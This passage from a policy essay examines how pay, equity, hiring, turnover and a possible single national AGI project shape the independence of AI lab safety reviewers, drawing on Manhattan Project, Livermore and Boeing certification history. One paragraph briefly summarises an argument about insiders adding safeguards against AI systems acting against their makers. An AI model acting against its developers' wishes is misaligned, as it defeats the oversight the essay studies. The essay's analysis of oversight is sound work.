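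A donor still gains when the share price rises, because the same shares will pay for more of the charity's work. The match makes this effect larger. If the reviewer kept $3 million of vested shares, a 5% fall in the price would cost them $150,000. If they pledged the shares and the company matched them three for one, the charity would stand to receive $12 million of stock, and the same fall would cost it $600,000. A reviewer who cared equally about the charity's money and their own would therefore have four times as much reason to worry about the price.

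This may matter especially to people who joined a lab for idealistic reasons. They could dismiss the prospect of a bigger house but still hesitate to take $600,000 from malaria prevention or AI safety research. Donors would surely not weigh a grant against a catastrophe in a clear case, but in an ambiguous one the wish to do good could influence them just as greed could, and they would find it harder to notice.

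Anthropic's own charitable fund adds to the effect. The company gave it about 847 million shares, and the board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by 50% above a baseline. If the baseline is the $83 listing price, as TechCrunch reported, the next addition would come at $124.50 a share and be worth roughly $42 billion. An employee who believed in the fund's work would have a reason to want the share price to reach that level.

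The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company describes these pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so they are not binding. Even if all seven founders fulfill their pledges, each will have about $4 billion left, and a 5% fall in the price would cost each about $200 million.

Donating shares removes the link to the share price only once the charity has sold them. Many employees cannot give away most of their stock until spring 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Even then, a charity or a donor-advised fund (an account that holds gifts until the donor recommends where to send them) might keep the shares in the hope that the price rises. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake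 to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. While the nonprofit holds the stake, its budget still depends on how well Anthropic does.

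## Who joins a lab's safety team and who stays

Pay only affects people a lab has already hired, but a safety unit's outlook also depends on who applies to join it, whom the lab picks and who later leaves. Economists call it self-selection when people sort themselves into jobs according to what they want or believe. Self-selection and hiring can move a unit closer to leadership's views even if nobody pressures its members and none of them changes their mind.

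Anthropic began with a selective exit of this kind. Seven OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders did so mainly because they thought OpenAI's leadership did not take safety seriously enough. Anthropic therefore started with staff who were worried about safety, and the people who stayed at OpenAI were presumably less worried on average.

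### How people reach Anthropic

Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan. Many also belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. People in these circles often know one another before anyone advertises a job. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described moving to the company after almost seven years at a foundation that had funded much of the research on AI safety. His new job was to help design the character of its Claude models.

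People also join safety teams through fellowships. Anthropic runs one in which outsiders spend several months on safety research with a staff mentor, and the training programme MATS pairs newcomers with mentors, some of whom work at labs. A mentor who has watched someone work for months can judge them far better than an interviewer. But the fellow also has months to learn which conclusions the mentor finds convincing, and the mentor may recommend the people who were easiest to work with.

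At most technology companies, leadership decides how many posts to fill, future colleagues interview the candidates, and the team's manager chooses among them. According to Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process*, the company uses Claude to find candidates and develop interview questions but leaves hiring decisions to people. No lab appears to publish who sits on the hiring panels for its safety jobs, or whether any panel members work outside the team's chain of command.

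In May 2025, Anthropic barred applicants from using AI to answer some questions because it wanted to see their "genuine interest and motivations for working at Anthropic", a spokesperson told Fortune (2025). By July, it allowed AI help with written applications but still banned it in most assessments and interviews, Fortune (2025) reported. On its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic asks candidates for non-technical jobs to have a real interest in its mission.

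These questions are reasonable, and they probably keep out some people who don't care about safety. They are harder for an applicant who cares a lot about safety but doubts that Anthropic should be building frontier models. That applicant might make a good reviewer, but would have to hide the doubt or find an unusually open-minded interviewer. Many would never apply. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed". If researchers like these stay away, Anthropic's hiring managers can be fair and still recruit mostly people who trust the company.

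Company-wide hiring trends may strengthen this filter. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that junior technical posts made up a smaller share of the company's hiring as AI agents took on more work. Hiring managers put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical expertise. Judgement is harder to test than coding ability, so interviewers may favour candidates whose judgement resembles their own.

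### Growth and turnover

By August 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned staff that more and more people were joining for the money rather than the mission, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), a Chinese article about competition for AI talent. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

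The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that the median Anthropic employee had been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). He based the estimate on the company's youth and fast growth, so it provides almost no evidence of how many people quit. If a company doubles its staff in nine months and nobody leaves, half of its employees will have been there for nine months or less.

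Shaya Zarkesh, a researcher who left Anthropic in the summer of 2026, wrote that few people leave. Anthropic does not seem to have published retention rates for its safety teams, which would be the most useful figures here. But growth can change a team's outlook even if nobody quits. Suppose 40 members of a team of 100 are willing to oppose leadership over a release, but only one in five recruits is. The share of the team willing to do so will fall to 30% when it reaches 200 people and 25% when it reaches 400.

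### Motivated workers and biased officials

Employers have good reasons to want staff who believe in the mission, as Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak show in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005). In a simple version of their model, a worker chooses an effort level *e*, which is also the chance that a project succeeds. Effort lowers the worker's utility by *e*²/2. Success brings the worker a bonus *b* and personal satisfaction θ, which is large only if the worker shares the employer's mission. The worker therefore chooses *e* = *b* + θ. An employer who values success at π does best with a bonus of (π − θ)/2, or no bonus if θ is larger than π.

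Suppose success is worth $80 to the employer, and each dollar the worker expects to gain from success adds one percentage point to its probability. A worker who cares only about pay gets a $40 bonus and succeeds 40% of the time. A worker who values success at $40 gets only a $20 bonus but succeeds 60% of the time. The second worker is also harder to bribe, because an outsider who wanted the project to fail would have to offer more than $60, compared with more than $40 for the first.

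Besley and Ghatak also warned that matching workers to missions can make an organisation conservative and resistant to change. For a safety reviewer, a lot depends on what makes the job satisfying. Someone who values finding dangerous flaws will look hard for them on modest pay. A reviewer who wants the lab to reach advanced AI before its rivals may be just as devoted and accept similar pay, but has a reason to want favourable test results.

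Canice Prendergast concluded in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2007) that an agency that relies on its officials to care about their work should hire biased ones, because people with strong feelings about an outcome put more effort into the case. The best bias depends on what the people they deal with want. A patient usually wants the correct treatment, so it helps if the doctor is on the patient's side. A suspect wants to go free whether guilty or innocent, so a police force may do better with officers who are somewhat hostile to suspects.

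A product team with a launch date is like the suspect because it wants approval whether or not the model is safe. Prendergast's argument therefore suggests hiring reviewers who are more suspicious of the product team than leadership is. These reviewers would raise more false alarms, and a lab would need someone else to catch those false alarms.

Prendergast also found that self-selection won't reliably supply the right people. Jobs of this kind tend to attract both the people the agency most wants to hire and those it least wants, because both groups care intensely about the decisions. A review post might appeal to someone eager to catch dangerous models and to someone eager to see models released, and both would truthfully tell an interviewer that they care about safety.

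### The belief that Anthropic must lead

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, an open letter dated November 26, Zarkesh (2026) describes how commitment can turn into support for the lab's own strategy. He writes that Anthropic sincerely selects for altruistic people, and that this helps explain what worries him. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to research training models to use computers and later led an internal infrastructure team, but he was not a safety reviewer.

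Zarkesh's argument starts from the belief, shared by many employees, that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good. Anyone who believes this has an altruistic reason to keep the company ahead, and so to accept compromises that help it stay there. As evidence, he traced how the company's strategy had changed. At first it was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

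This reasoning depends on a low opinion of competitors. If OpenAI's leaders turned out to be fairly trustworthy, the case for racing ahead of them would weaken. Zarkesh thought this gave Anthropic an incentive to keep distrusting them. Individual employees had a similar incentive, because people who have built their identity around altruism find it very painful to consider that their work may do harm. He wrote that he did not see how motivated his own reasoning was until he left. While still there, he had compared the company's culture to a hive mind, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026).

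People who quit also have a motive to believe they were right, because they want their sacrifice to have been worthwhile. Zarkesh gave up a job at Anthropic, one of the world's most valuable companies, and then spent three months talking to hundreds of people outside it, which made him more confident in his decision to leave. His account of Anthropic's strategy is stronger evidence than his increased confidence, because outsiders can check it against the company's published policies.

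Anthropic does not appear to have answered the letter directly. A spokesperson gave Nolan the company's usual defence that week, saying it had tried to create a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. Amodei has argued that a leading developer's safety advances eventually spread to other companies, and he announced around the same time that Anthropic would slow parts of its work on its next models, IT之家 reported. Zarkesh credited the company with delaying its next big training run and moving a substantial number of capability researchers to safety. These decisions suggest that Anthropic's staff can sometimes accept the risk of falling behind, although Zarkesh thought the bar for such decisions had been very high.

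### How critics disappear

Suppose 40 of a safety unit's 100 staff are critics who would oppose leadership if they thought a release was too dangerous. Each year, 30% of the critics leave out of frustration, while 10% of the other staff leave. The lab fills every vacancy, but only one in five replacements is a critic.

In the first year, 12 critics and 6 others leave. On average, 3.6 of the 18 replacements are critics, so the number of critics falls from 40 to about 32. It falls to about 25 after the second year and 21 after the third. If *C* is the number of critics now, next year's number is 0.74*C* + 2, so the number of critics eventually settles at 2/0.26, or about 8.

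Nobody in this example dismisses or threatens a critic, but the effect on reviews would still be large. If the lab picked three reviewers at random from the original unit, the chance that at least one was a critic would be about 79%. Once the number of critics had fallen to 8, the chance would be about 22%.

The unit might look healthy throughout. It would still have 100 people, its surveys might show rising morale, and its members might agree with each other more often. Leadership could sincerely report that the safety staff supported its decisions.

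Real critics are harder to identify than those in the example, and some leave for reasons unrelated to their views. The example also assumes that nobody changes their mind, but staff may become more critical after an incident or less critical after years among friends. The clearest sign of selective exit comes from OpenAI, where a former employee estimated that nearly half of the staff focused on long-term risks had left by August 2024. If Zarkesh is right that few people leave Anthropic, recruitment has probably mattered more than departures there.

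Joe Benton's move from Anthropic's safety team to METR in August 2026 fits the pattern. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. He wanted to help show that independent checks are possible. Because his move took a critic from Anthropic to an outside evaluator, it may have improved oversight of the industry while making Anthropic's safety team a little less critical.

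### Should safety-minded people join or leave?

People worried about AI have disagreed for years about whether to take safety jobs at AI labs. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, has recommended some of these jobs while warning that other work at labs could do harm. Critics objected that its job board also listed product development and technical support jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, and didn't warn applicants about the race between the two companies. The nonprofit removed one of the disputed listings but kept most of the others.

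These critics think that safety work at a lab can do more harm than good. In their view, methods for making models follow instructions also make the models easier to sell, and a respected safety team helps a lab recruit idealistic engineers and resist stricter rules. Safety staff may also have a mostly ceremonial role because they can never keep up with the colleagues scaling up the models. Defenders reply that capability researchers take the danger more seriously if they have lunch with someone who is worried about it. They add that insiders can record ignored warnings and will already be in place if the company's politics change.

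*Ten people on the inside* (2025), by Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, makes a narrower case for staying. He imagines a lab in a great hurry, whose leadership cares little about AI systems acting against their makers' wishes. About ten employees do care, and they have a small budget. They can't stop the lab, but they can add safeguards that take few resources and don't inconvenience colleagues much, and outside researchers can develop methods for them to use. This is a good argument for having someone competent there when such a safeguard matters. But the ten also have to remain welcome, so over time the group may come to consist of people who ask for little.

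In an October 2026 open letter to researchers, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio, 2026), Yoshua Bengio rejected the case for staying. He admitted that he had once fallen into motivated reasoning himself, playing down colleagues' warnings so that he could go on with work he loved. He granted that lab employees have far more information and resources than outsiders, but he thought their safety efforts were not slowing the race enough, partly because those efforts sometimes conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he runs that is trying to build safer AI, and told readers it needed people like them.

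The blogger Scott Alexander argued against this advice at the end of the month in *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026). SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that concerned companies should stop regardless of what their rivals do, and that concerned employees should quit even if they work on alignment. Alexander's first choice was a global pause. If that fails, he wrote, the world's best chance is for the most safety-minded companies to lead, use that lead to study alignment at the last moment, and have the best possible alignment teams when they do. He argued that telling those teams to quit would damage this backup plan.

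Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agreed that a pause may well fail and that the world needs a backup plan. But he thought reasonable forms of quitting and speaking out would probably help even then, and that public resignations clearly raise the alarm. Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to the backup plan itself in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He wrote that it amounts to the same thing as openly nationalist plans to win the race, because both assume that "we are the good guys" and should therefore speed up. Alexander replied that he would still prefer a pause agreed among the leading companies to a race between them, and accepted that they might fail to arrange one (extract in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*).

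If a call to leave persuaded half of the 40 critics in the example 100-person unit to quit at once, and the lab replaced them in the usual way, the unit would have roughly 24 critics. Ordinary turnover would produce the same drop in a little over two years. Leaving is worthwhile only if the departures achieve more outside the lab than 16 critics would have achieved inside it.

That seems plausible for someone who can draw public attention, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned, or who moves to an organisation with real access to the labs. It seems less plausible for a little-known reviewer whose replacement will be more willing to approve things. Bengio's advice suits staff who train more capable models better than it suits reviewers, because a safety team loses nothing directly when those staff leave.

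### Changing who joins and who stays

A lab could try to hire more critics, keep them longer, or both. Here is how each option would change the unit of 100, which starts with 40 critics.

| Change | Critics after three years | Critics in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 8 |
| Half of replacements are critics | 33 | 25 |
| Critics leave no more often than others | 35 | 20 |
| Both | 43 | 50 |

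Neither change alone keeps the number of critics at 40. If critics kept leaving at 30% a year, two-thirds of replacements would have to be critics to maintain that number, and few labs could find that many or would want to hire them.

Putting outsiders on hiring panels is probably the easiest of these remedies to introduce. An academic or a member of an evaluation group could ask questions that a future colleague might avoid, such as when the candidate last told a manager that a project should stop. Outsiders who could only veto candidates might keep out the most compliant ones, but they could not bring in critics whom nobody had shortlisted. They would have more effect if they could fill some posts themselves. If they chose a third of the replacements and picked only critics, the long-run number of critics would rise from 8 to about 23. However, outsiders often belong to the same networks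 as the lab's staff.

A lab that recruits sceptics must decide what they should be sceptical about. Worry about AI in general matters less than whether a reviewer will give an unwelcome verdict to people they like. Candidates can easily say they would do this, so a hiring panel should look at what they have done before. The panel could also give them ambiguous results from an old test whose outcome the lab now knows, tell them the launch is a week away, and see what they recommend.

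Besley and Ghatak's model suggests that a lab will have to pay sceptics more, because they get less satisfaction from its success. They may also quit sooner if their managers treat every objection as disloyalty. A lab that pays more to hire sceptics and then ignores them would mostly get higher turnover.

Exit interviews could help a board find out why people leave. Human resources staff usually conduct them and report to leadership, so the board would need its own interviewer and full transcripts. Departing staff may still hold back, especially if they own shares in the company or want a reference. A second interview several months later might help, since Zarkesh recognised his motivated reasoning only after he had left.

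The board could also compare the departure rate among staff who opposed a release with the rate among everyone else. In the unit of 100, if 12 of 40 critics and 6 of 60 others left in a year, the difference would be hard to attribute to chance. At the same rates, a unit of 20 would lose two or three critics and one other person, which could easily be a coincidence, so the board of a small lab would have to rely mainly on what departing staff told it.

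## A single AGI developer as the only employer

A safety researcher who falls out with one frontier lab can usually look for work at another. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, which tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The figures cover technical staff in general, and safety staff may move differently. If the four labs had been a single project, 60% of these people's new jobs would have been with the employer they had just left.

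### Proposals for one project

Supporters of a single project often compare it to the Manhattan Project. Leopold Aschenbrenner expected officials in Washington to start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. He made this forecast in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, after OpenAI dismissed him that spring. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended such a project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues for government involvement on security grounds, saying that spies and saboteurs can get into the labs too easily and that China has almost certainly penetrated all of them.

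Other proposals would have several governments share the work. Forethought, a research organisation, published a plain-English draft treaty alongside *An international project to develop AGI*. Its overview, *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), describes most of this research as work in progress that Forethought does not plan to continue.

In 2026, American politicians discussed weaker forms of control. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). In June, President Trump spoke favorably of partial government ownership, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The journalist Spencer Ackerman went further in October, calling for nationalization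 in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026).

If a government owned all the AGI labs, they could still compete for staff. But the government could also forbid each lab to hire anyone another had dismissed. Researchers would then in effect face a single employer, even if the labs remained separate companies.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) expects that a single project would reduce racing between Western developers but concentrate power. It guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that merging the developers would do more harm than good. The paper is about strategy rather than staffing, but it warns that fewer people outside the project would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. Exposing it would then depend more on the project's own safety staff.

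### How monopsony lowers pay

An employer without rivals must offer higher pay to attract more workers, and it usually has to give its current staff the same raise. Hiring one more person therefore costs more than that person's wage.

Economists use an elasticity, *e*, to measure how strongly the supply of workers responds to pay. If *e* is 4, a 1% raise attracts 4% more workers. The full cost of one more worker is the wage multiplied by 1 + 1/*e*. The employer stops hiring when this cost reaches the worker's marginal product, which is the value that one more worker adds. Rearranging gives:

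wage = marginal product × *e*/(1 + *e*)

Workers get 80% of the value they add when *e* = 4, and 50% when *e* = 1. When many employers compete, *e* is very high for each of them, so workers get nearly all of that value.

Suppose a project employs 100 researchers at $800,000 each, and the elasticity of labor supply to the project, *e*, is 4. To attract one more, it must raise everyone's pay by 0.25%, or $2,000. The new researcher costs $802,000, and the raises for the other 100 cost another $200,000. The total is about $1 million, so the project will stop hiring if another researcher would add less than that in value.

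The value of *e* would vary between jobs. An engineer who could just as well write software for a bank would leave if the project cut pay. Someone who specialises in testing whether frontier models deceive people could use that skill in few other places, so the project could pay them less. A government project might not follow the formula, since it could use civil service pay scales or match the old labs' salaries to keep people from leaving.

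### The price of dissent

A reviewer's independence depends more on the gap between their job and the next best one than on how much they are paid. If there are rival labs, a researcher who earns $1 million a year and loses their job for opposing a release might go three months without pay and then earn $950,000 a year elsewhere. Over three years, they would earn about $2.61 million instead of $3 million, a loss of $0.39 million.

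With only one project, a dismissed researcher's next best job might be at a university or an ordinary software company, at $250,000 a year. Even if the researcher starts immediately, the loss over three years is $2.25 million, nearly six times the loss with rival labs. A researcher willing to accept an expected loss of $50,000 for the sake of conscience would speak up despite a 12% chance of dismissal if there were rival labs, but would stay silent at even a 3% chance if there were only one project.

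If the project used its position to cut pay, a researcher would have less to lose by dissenting. The figures below are based on the assumption that one more researcher adds $1 million a year.

| Situation | Annual pay | Loss over three years | Share of three years' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival labs | $1 million | $0.39 million | 13% |
| One project, same pay | $1 million | $2.25 million | 75% |
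| One project, *e* = 4 | $0.8 million | $1.65 million | 69% |
| One project, *e* = 1 | $0.5 million | $0.75 million | 50% |

Even on half pay, the researcher would lose almost twice as much as they would if there were rival labs, and would probably have less in savings. A project that wanted obedient staff would have a reason to pay them generously.

The example assumes that rival labs would want the researcher. If they all turned away people with a reputation for blocking releases, having several labs would help the researcher very little. The example also leaves out equity, which a government project might not offer.

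A researcher dismissed from the only AGI project would have no rival lab to join, so they might have no frontier models to test, and their skills could be out of date within a year or two. If the project's research was secret, they could not show a new employer what they had done or give the public evidence for their warning. Losing their security clearance could also shut them out of other government work.

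### DeepMind's non-compete clauses

Some researchers already face a temporary version of this problem because non-compete clauses bar them from working for a rival for a set period after they leave. Heise's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year* reports that, according to former Google DeepMind employees, six months was common and some senior researchers had to wait a year, while DeepMind kept paying their salaries.

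Google defended DeepMind's noncompete clauses as standard, but critics said they might push researchers abroad, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). California bans such clauses. In the UK, where DeepMind is based, they are valid if they reasonably protect the employer's business, according to TechSpot. The British government announced plans in 2023 to limit them to three months but had not done so by the 2024 election, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

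A paid non-compete could reduce the financial cost of dissent. If a lab kept paying the $1 million researcher for a year after a dismissal, and the researcher then took the $950,000 job, the loss over three years would be only $100,000. An unpaid non-compete of the same length would raise the loss to $1.1 million. Either way, the researcher would spend a year away from frontier models, which is a long time in this field.

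### Rotblat and Oppenheimer

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the Manhattan Project on principle. He had joined its laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, with the British team in 1944 because he wanted the Allies to have a bomb that could deter Hitler from using one. When it became clear late that year that Germany had abandoned its own project, he asked to go home. *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, from the Nuclear Museum, describes him as the only scientist who left for moral reasons.

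Rotblat recalled some 40 years later, in *Rotblat Account*, that the laboratory's intelligence chief responded with a thick dossier accusing him of planning to give atomic secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat easily disproved the accusations, but he had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, even though his superior, James Chadwick, had approved the visits. The intelligence chief admitted that the dossier was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat agreed with Chadwick to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His colleagues therefore could not tell from his departure that he thought the work had lost its purpose.

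Rotblat at least had somewhere else to work. He asked to return to the University of Liverpool, according to the online archive Digital Commonwealth, and later moved into medical physics.

Some of Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos agreed with him but stayed because they feared for their careers. But he thought the most common reason for staying, among those with doubts, was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others believed it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. He also thought that most of the scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work. If he was right, making it easier to leave would have led only a few more scientists to do so.

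In 1949 Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of nuclear weapons development, against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the commission denied him a security clearance after a hearing that lasted several weeks. Lost pay was at most a small part of the harm, since he kept his job as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The larger loss was that he could no longer see secret research or advise the government on it.

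The charges against Oppenheimer combined his opposition to the hydrogen bomb with his past communist associations and lies he admitted telling security officers. As with the OpenAI dismissals in October 2026, it is hard to tell how much the security complaints mattered, because nearly everyone on a secret project eventually breaks a rule. The US Energy Secretary voided the decision against Oppenheimer in 2022, long after his death.

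### A second weapons laboratory

Los Alamos was only briefly the sole US laboratory designing nuclear weapons. The physicist Edward Teller thought there were too many obstacles to building a hydrogen bomb there, so he left and lobbied for a second laboratory, according to Nuclear Engineering International. It opened in Livermore, California, on September 2, 1952 (*A Short History of the Laboratory*, Science & Technology Review, 1998).

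Teller was only one of the reasons a second nuclear weapons laboratory was created at Livermore. Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, found that both Oppenheimer and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission changed their minds about a second laboratory, partly because a group of young Berkeley physicists, who had proved themselves during a 1951 bomb test, could staff an existing site. A government planning a single AGI project would have a similar reason to leave one existing lab out of the merger, because keeping a rival team would be much easier than rebuilding one later.

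Livermore's job was to work on designs that differed from those at Los Alamos. Its first few designs failed in tests in 1953 and 1954, but later ones were succeeding by 1955. According to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), the second laboratory reduced the risk of groupthink. In one case, Los Alamos showed that a Livermore concept for an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion would not work.

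People inside Livermore found it much harder to challenge that laser. Roy Woodruff, who directed weapons development there, thought that Teller and a colleague, Lowell Wood, had misled senior officials about it. He resigned from the post in 1985. In April 1987 he filed a grievance alleging that Livermore's director had retaliated against him, according to the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

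The GAO later found that much of what Teller had said matched other scientists' early optimism, but that some of his predictions went well beyond theirs. The week after the GAO's report, Energy Secretary John Herrington sided with Teller and warned weapons scientists not to air such disputes in public (Los Angeles Times, *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*). Woodruff still worked at Livermore, in another job. He had put his house up for sale in case his position became untenable, and he believed people were subtly keeping information from him.

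The government got a second opinion on the laser from Los Alamos, but Los Alamos was not a fully separate employer for Woodruff to turn to. The University of California managed both laboratories, and the Department of Energy provided most of Livermore's money.

A second team is not necessarily more cautious, either. Teller wanted a second laboratory, Livermore, because he thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly, and the two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. A second AI team could likewise attract people who find the first one's safety reviews too strict.

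### Would one project tolerate more dissent?

A single project might have less reason to punish reviewers. Today, a lab that delays a release can lose customers to a rival within weeks. Without Western competitors, leadership could more easily accept a month's delay and might be less likely to resent the reviewer who asked for it.

The difference would have to be large to offset the higher expected cost of dissent. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of dismissal from one of several labs has an expected cost of about $39,000. To keep the cost that low, a single project would need to reduce the chance of dismissal to 1.7%.

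Race pressure may not fall that far. Forethought points out that teams inside one project could still race each other and that China might speed up in response. A government that created the project to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause at a crucial moment. A reviewer who asked for a delay could then be accused of helping an enemy, which few reviewers at a private company have to worry about.

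The other argument for a single project is that scarce researchers, who already have a lot of influence over their employers, would keep bargaining power because a project with no rivals would still need them. Economists call a market with one buyer and one seller a bilateral monopoly. If losing a specialist would cost the project $10 million a year, and the specialist's next best job pays $250,000, both sides gain from any salary between those amounts. The monopsony formula can't be used to predict the salary in this case, because it depends on which side can more easily walk away.

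Researchers have already used this kind of influence in dealings with the government. They complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, according to Curi, and a source close to the administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. A government that took over the labs would still depend on many of the same people, but a government might see a takeover as a way to stop them from interfering.

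Staff could be most powerful if they acted together, since a strike at the only project would stop all frontier development in the West. US law forbids federal employees to strike, but this ban would not apply if the staff worked for a private contractor.

### Making it easier to leave or object

A second team under another employer would probably help most of the available remedies. If it hired the dismissed researcher at $800,000 a year, three months after the dismissal, the researcher's loss over three years would fall from $2.25 million to $0.8 million, and the researcher could keep working with frontier models. The second team would need to be able to hire without the first project's approval, and its money should come from a different source. *Warhead politics*, a thesis by Sybil Francis on the two weapons laboratories, lists congressional support for competition as one of the forces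 that shaped their work. An AI team with its own sponsors would be harder to close after it reached an unwelcome verdict.

A less expensive option would keep the team that builds a system and the team that reviews it under one employer. In the 1980s, Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, set up a full-time assessment team that reported to its top two leaders instead of to the designers. This arrangement gives reviewers some distance from the people whose work they check, but they have no other employer to go to if those leaders turn against them.

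Governments could also centralise only part of the work. Forethought suggests a project that does the initial training and safety testing, while private companies adapt the models and sell access. Safety staff could then find jobs at several companies. But the people who first test the most powerful models, and whose objections could matter most, would still have only one possible employer.

Guaranteed posts outside the project would give more people the security that Rotblat had. A university could, for example, promise to take back staff who join the project. But a post paying $250,000 a year would only guarantee the next best job in the example, and the researcher would still lose $2.25 million. An outside fund could top up the salary to $800,000 for three years, reducing the loss to $600,000. Supporting five new people each year would cost $8.25 million per group, a small sum for a national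 AI project. The fund would need to pay only people who had recorded a safety objection, or staff might use it to finance a career change. Even then, someone about to lose their job for poor work might file an objection just to qualify.

A portable clearance would stay valid after the holder left the project, so a second team, a regulator or a congressional committee could hire them quickly. An agency independent of the project should decide whether to revoke it. In Oppenheimer's case, the commission whose policy he had opposed also made the final decision on his clearance. A clearance alone would not give a former employee access to any particular model, because governments also require a reason to see each secret.

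Funded academic access would let researchers practise their skills without working for either team. Governments could pay universities to maintain secure sites where cleared researchers test recent models. To prevent one AGI project from getting too far ahead, Forethought proposes making it sell other projects the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. Universities could get such models too. Researchers could use them to keep their methods current, but might miss dangers that appear only in the strongest model.

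Security officials would have reason to object, since each new site is another place from which a spy could steal a model. Preventing such theft is one of the main arguments for a single project. Governments could reduce the risk by keeping the models in the project's own data centres and having academics test them there, but the project's leaders could then turn away researchers they disliked unless someone else controlled the visitor list.

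## Boeing employees who certify aircraft for the regulator

Some Boeing engineers check their employer's work on behalf of a regulator that can keep the product off the market, an advantage that few AI safety researchers have. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new American airliner before airlines can fly it. The agency has too few engineers to check everything, so it lets a unit of Boeing employees approve many parts of a design on its behalf. The unit's members must act independently of Boeing when they do this work, but Boeing pays them and decides on their promotions.

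The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk certification work and keep new or critical work for its own staff, but it delegated much more. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX, and by November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, Boeing had 79 of 91, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the report after two MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

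### From individual engineers to a company unit

The FAA used to individually appoint the engineers who certified aircraft on its behalf, as "designated engineering representatives". Some worked for manufacturers and others were independent consultants, but they dealt regularly with the FAA contact who oversaw their work. In 2005 the FAA created a programme that let companies hold this authority, and Boeing joined it in 2009. From then on, Boeing chose and managed the members of its certification unit with little involvement from the FAA.

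The unit had about 1,500 members around the time of the crashes. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, or one engineer for about every 60 members. Boeing managers and advisers passed questions between the two groups, partly to limit how many reached the FAA's experts. An international review of the MAX's certification found that these intermediaries prevented unit members from raising concerns freely with the FAA.

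Boeing paid its engineers under both systems, so pay alone cannot explain any difference between the two. An engineer who had worked under both told The Seattle Times that the earlier representatives expected to lose their livelihood if they stopped deciding as the FAA would. "That check is no longer there," the engineer said. But the FAA has rarely removed anyone. In one case, it refused to renew a representative's appointment more than three years after it first had concerns about the representative's work. Regular contact with the FAA may have done more than the threat of removal to keep engineers loyal to it.

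US airlines had one passenger death on roughly 90 million flights between 2010 and 2018, a record the FAA could cite in support of the new system. But most of the planes flying in those years had designs that the FAA had approved before Boeing's unit existed. The 787 and the 737 MAX, both developed under the new system, were each grounded worldwide over safety problems.

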